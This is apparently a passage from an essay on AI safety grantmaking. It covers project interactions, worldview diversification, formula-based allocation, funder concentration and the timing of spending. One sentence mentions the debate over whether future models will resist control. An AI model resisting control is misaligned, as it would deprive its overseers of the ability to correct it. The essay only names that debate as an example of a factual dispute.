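Reviewers who score proposals separately can't record that one project makes another more or less useful. Suppose B's tests would show which models are dangerous enough to need D's protection, and this makes the pair worth 1 point more than the sum of their scores. B and D then total 5.4 and become the best set. If another funder is already paying for tests much like B's, B might be worth only half its score, which would make A and D the best set.

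A funder can write these effects as a bonus or penalty for each pair of projects, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Four projects have six pairs, and the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025 have 3,916. That is too many to estimate individually, so a funder could ask reviewers to name only the pairs where they expect a large effect.

Grantees can also damage each other's work. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which describes how that research organisation divides money among charitable funds, warns that one bad action in policy can harm the prospects of related projects. Rethink Priorities thinks the problem may be most serious among AI grantmakers, because several groups they fund try to influence policy in the same places. Its model leaves out these effects.

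Projects may also fail together because they rely on the same view of AI risk. Suppose the main danger is equally likely to be misaligned AI or misuse and theft, and suppose A and C help only against misaligned AI while B and D help only against misuse and theft. To keep the same average score, each project must be worth twice its score if the danger it addresses is the main one, and nothing otherwise.

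| Set | If misaligned AI is the main danger | If misuse and theft are | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| B and C | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| B and D | 0 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

B and D have a 50% chance of achieving nothing. An investor would dislike that, but Karnofsky (2016) argues in *Worldview Diversification* that a philanthropist needn't, because doing no good has no special consequence comparable to bankruptcy. On his view, the funder should compare the averages and ignore the spread. The funder still has reason to be wary of B and D, because the second project against misuse may add less than the first. The table's averages, which assume it adds its full value, would then be wrong.

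### Fixed shares or one threshold

A funder can deal with falling returns by giving each research area a fixed share of the budget. Suppose it reserves $300,000 for misaligned AI and $300,000 for misuse and theft. It can't afford A, so it funds C and B. If it reserves $400,000 and $200,000 instead, it funds A and D. The funder sets these shares before reading any proposals, and they determine which projects it funds, so this method relies on the funder knowing roughly how much each area deserves.

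A funder that uses one score threshold for every area assumes that a 3 in computer security means the same as a 3 in alignment theory. If security specialists score more harshly than theorists do, security will lose funding even when its projects are just as good. Giving each area a fixed share of the budget prevents that, but the funder then risks paying for a mediocre project in one area while rejecting an excellent one in another.

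Rethink Priorities makes a similar case against fixing each area's share of the budget first. It argues that people judge a project partly by their impression of its whole area, even though projects within an area differ enormously, and that fixed shares become outdated as the best opportunities get funded. This is persuasive for a funder that can compare projects across areas. For one that can't, a workable compromise is to set shares, then compare the weakest project it accepted in each area with the best one it rejected elsewhere, and move money only when the rejected project is much better.

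Open Philanthropy described a related principle in 2018, which it called "outlier opportunities". In its example, campaigns for caged hens do the equivalent of improving five years of human life per dollar, and the best ordinary health charities improve one year per $500. A funder then gets a rare chance to improve two years of human life per dollar. This grant is 1,000 times better than the usual health grant but less than half as good as the hen campaigns, so a funder that judged every grant by a single measure would never make it. Open Philanthropy thought a funder unsure how much animals matter should usually make it.

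### Dividing money among worldviews

Karnofsky uses *worldview* to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as reducing the risk of global catastrophes or helping farm animals. *Worldview diversification* means giving substantial money to the causes favoured by each worldview the funder finds plausible.

His main argument relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that, beyond a certain point, giving ten times as much to a cause such as AI risk would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten units of money to divide among ten worldviews, and the first unit does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 in each of the others. Putting everything into the best one does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while spreading the money evenly does 5 + 9 = 14.

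If the same pattern held at every scale, the funder would do the most good with an uneven split, giving the best worldview just over half the money and each of the others about 5%, for a total of 15.7. If the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the rest, putting everything into it would beat spreading the money evenly. Karnofsky accepted that a worldview many times better than the others would probably outweigh falling returns, but he thought the plausible ones were roughly comparable.

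His guess about AI risk now looks dated, or at least Coefficient Giving acts as if it were. He thought tens of millions of dollars a year could probably pay for the best opportunities over the following decade. By his rule, the roughly sixfold rise the foundation expects in its AI safety spending between 2024 and 2026 would do only about 70% more good. The field has grown a great deal since 2016, so the extra money would probably do more good than his rule implies.

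Karnofsky also imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will support each person's favourite cause until returns start to fall. The rich person would achieve about half as much as they could have by their own standards, but everyone else would gain far more.

The other common argument is that some values have no shared unit. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a funder with a 10% belief that a chicken counts at least 1% as much as a person and a 90% belief that it counts for nothing. The same beliefs can favor chickens or people, depending on the unit. If the unit is a human life, a chicken is worth at least 0.1% of a person on average, which is enough for chickens to dominate the budget. If the unit is a chicken's life, a person is worth at most 100 chickens on the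 first view and an astronomical number on the second, so people dominate.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own standards. It expected at least half to go to improving the long-term future and about 10% to straightforward charity. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, lists four worldviews in *Worldview Diversification*: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. It generally divides money among them by how credible it finds each one, but says it has no precise formula.

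Most disputes within AI safety, such as whether future models will resist control, are about facts. A funder can put odds on the answer and compare A and B by the harm they would avert, so the argument from incomparable values gives it little reason to split its money between them. A better reason is that the returns from each project fall as it receives more money.

### Turning worldviews into a formula

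In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that allocates money by formula. The formula gives each worldview a *credence*, or degree of belief, and scores every charitable fund under each worldview. Money is then allocated in steps of $2 million, and a recipient's score falls as it receives more. Because there is no agreed way to combine worldviews, the fund uses six methods and takes a weighted average of their results.

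The choice of method can matter a lot. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* compares a worldview that uses the average outcome with one that gives less weight to the most optimistic outcomes. The second counts outcomes fully up to the 97.5th percentile, then reduces their weight rapidly to zero at the 99.9th. Both worldviews give moral weight only to people.

| Fund | Score on the average outcome | Score on the sceptical view |
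|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (preventing pandemics) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The first two scores are very large because they include all the future generations that an extinction would prevent. They turn negative when the best outcomes get no weight, because the grants are then slightly harmful on balance in the model.

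Suppose a donor has $10 million and gives the sceptical view 80% credence. If the donor splits the money between the worldviews in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far larger than 20,000. For GiveWell to get the whole $10 million, the donor's credence in the first view would have to fall to about 4%. The AI fund gets nothing under either method.

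Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, found the same problem with a wider set of moral theories. With the same beliefs, the choice of method could determine whether at least 75% of the money went to global health, to animal welfare or to preventing catastrophes. Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, concludes that nobody should be very confident that one cause is best. Averaging six methods is a reasonable response, but someone still has to choose the six and their weights.

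One critic objected to who was making these choices. He used AI to sort the researchers by their past work and found that half had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He thought this mattered because the researchers' model might require hundreds of subjective decisions. The organisation's head replied that the critic had listed the wrong people, that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that supporters of every cause had accused the team of favouring the others.

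Complaints from every side don't show that the team is neutral, and the critic's count was crude, as he partly conceded. The head's better answer was that the inputs are public and anyone can change them. One of them reduces the value of work outside AI by 40% to account for AI's effects, a figure the head chose after informally asking several people. He said raising it to 90% would send little extra money to AI. A group with different backgrounds could set all the inputs independently, and comparing the two allocations would show how much the choice of researchers matters.

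The fund's size raises another difficulty. According to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, the fund's first round distributed just over $700,000, using a split calculated for a budget of $200 million. The amount distributed was less than half of one $2 million step, so falling returns are a weak reason to divide the money. Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on a single area.

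### When one funder dominates the field

Manifund's table of AI safety funders adds up to about $566 million of giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of this, or 72%. The foundation's own figure for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding was $351 million, which would make its share 69%. The table lists no governments, and it may count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through each other. It may also understate Coefficient Giving's share, because the estimate includes only public grants, according to a note in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

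*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that concentration depends on how much grantees rely on a funder as well as how many funders exist. It claims that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. In Manifund's 2025 figures, the only exception is Longview Philanthropy, which gave about a seventh as much. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving's share to fall to 54% in 2026, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation and others are growing. Another edition of the bulletin has a higher forecast for Longview's giving, which would bring the share down to about 50%.

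A small funder in such a field has to guess what the largest funder will do. Suppose the chances that someone else would pay for A, B, C and D are 50%, 70%, 10% and 20%. Multiplying each score by the chance that nobody else would pay gives 1.50, 0.84, 1.80 and 1.28. The best set for $600,000 is now C and D, with 3.08 points, and B drops from second place to last.

That calculation undervalues B, though. If the small funder pays for B, the large one keeps $300,000 and can fund the next project on its own list. The small funder has then indirectly paid for that project, and loses out only if the project is worse than what the small funder could have bought itself. Rethink Priorities notes that such effects are hard to model because nobody has data on what other funders would have done, but suspects they matter less in small fields, where fewer funders are likely to step in.

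A grant can also attract other funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation of $919,000 was about 3% of the total. It may have reassured the other funders or merely saved them some money, but the announcement doesn't show which.

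Having several funders protects less against mistakes when they share advisers. If three funders each have a 30% chance of overlooking a good project, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 2.7% chance that all three will miss it. If they all rely on the same person's advice, the chance is 30%. The ARM Fund and Lightcone Commons both have people in common with the Long-Term Future Fund, so an applicant rejected by all three may have had far fewer than three independent reviews.

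### Comparing grants with stated priorities

In its estimates for 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund assigned 40% of the money to two specialised groups of evaluators, one for freedom and one for fairness. Applications that applicants themselves labelled as serving one or both goals received $15.42 million, or 45% of the total, which is close to the plan. But the fairness evaluators recommended only 5% of the money, against a planned 20%, so if the fund meant to give those evaluators influence, it fell well short of its goal.

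The fund's choices also differ from the priorities in the IAPS survey, which ranked evaluations near the top and theory near the bottom. By a rough count, six recipients that work on the mathematical theory of agents received $1.67 million, three times as much as METR, a leading evaluation group. The fund never promised to follow the survey, and it may have left evaluations to richer funders. A funder that followed the survey's ranking without checking what others were funding could easily have added money where it was least needed.

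Coefficient Giving is harder to check. About a third of its giving went to AI safety in 2025. If that work receives the expected $1 billion in 2026, it will make up more than half of the foundation's giving unless the total roughly doubles. The foundation probably hasn't changed its opinion of each worldview's credibility that much in a year. More likely, it sees unusually good or urgent opportunities, or new donors want to give to AI. An increase driven by new donors would be weak evidence of the foundation's own priorities, because donors can support its funds individually.

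### Spending now or later

A funder can also save its money for later grants. In 2018, Open Philanthropy decided that each bucket should have its own test for whether to make a grant or wait, because finding a good grant for animals doesn't help a funder decide whether to save the money meant for catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy thought its giving might not peak for ten years or more.

For AI safety, the main cost of waiting is that advanced AI may arrive first. A dollar saved for one year is worth, compared with a dollar spent today:

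value of waiting = (1 − p) × (1 + r) × (1 + g)

Here p is the chance that the money comes too late to help, r is the return on investment, and g is how much better the funder's choices become in a year. With p at 20% and r at 7%, the funder's choices would have to improve by 17% to make waiting worthwhile. With p at 5%, waiting would be slightly better even if they didn't improve.

Spending everything at once is also wasteful, because each extra dollar does less good. Suppose Karnofsky's rule applies to each year's budget, so that spending ten times as much in a year does twice as much good. A funder with enough money for ten years could spend it all now or spread it evenly over those years.

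| Chance each year that it becomes too late | Good done by spending it all now | Good done by spreading it over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 |
| 20% | 2 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 |

Even a funder that expects AI to arrive soon should therefore hold some money back, unless it thinks the field can absorb a large increase without much waste. The table makes waiting look better than it is, because late grants leave researchers less time to finish and developers less time to use the results. The funder should therefore spend more in early years than in later ones.

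A sudden increase in funding can also cause trouble when it ends. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving described one increase in its giving as a one-off surge, not a new baseline. An organisation that hires permanent staff with temporary funding may have to dismiss them two years later. A funder could therefore spread a large grant over several years or tell grantees what to expect.

Projects also differ in how long they can wait. Alignment theory may take ten years to become useful, so a funder who wants C should pay for it early, even if nobody will need the results until much later. B's tests will need updating for each new generation of models, so the funder should keep back some money to repeat them. D has to finish before anyone builds a model worth stealing, because it can't recover a copy that has already been stolen.
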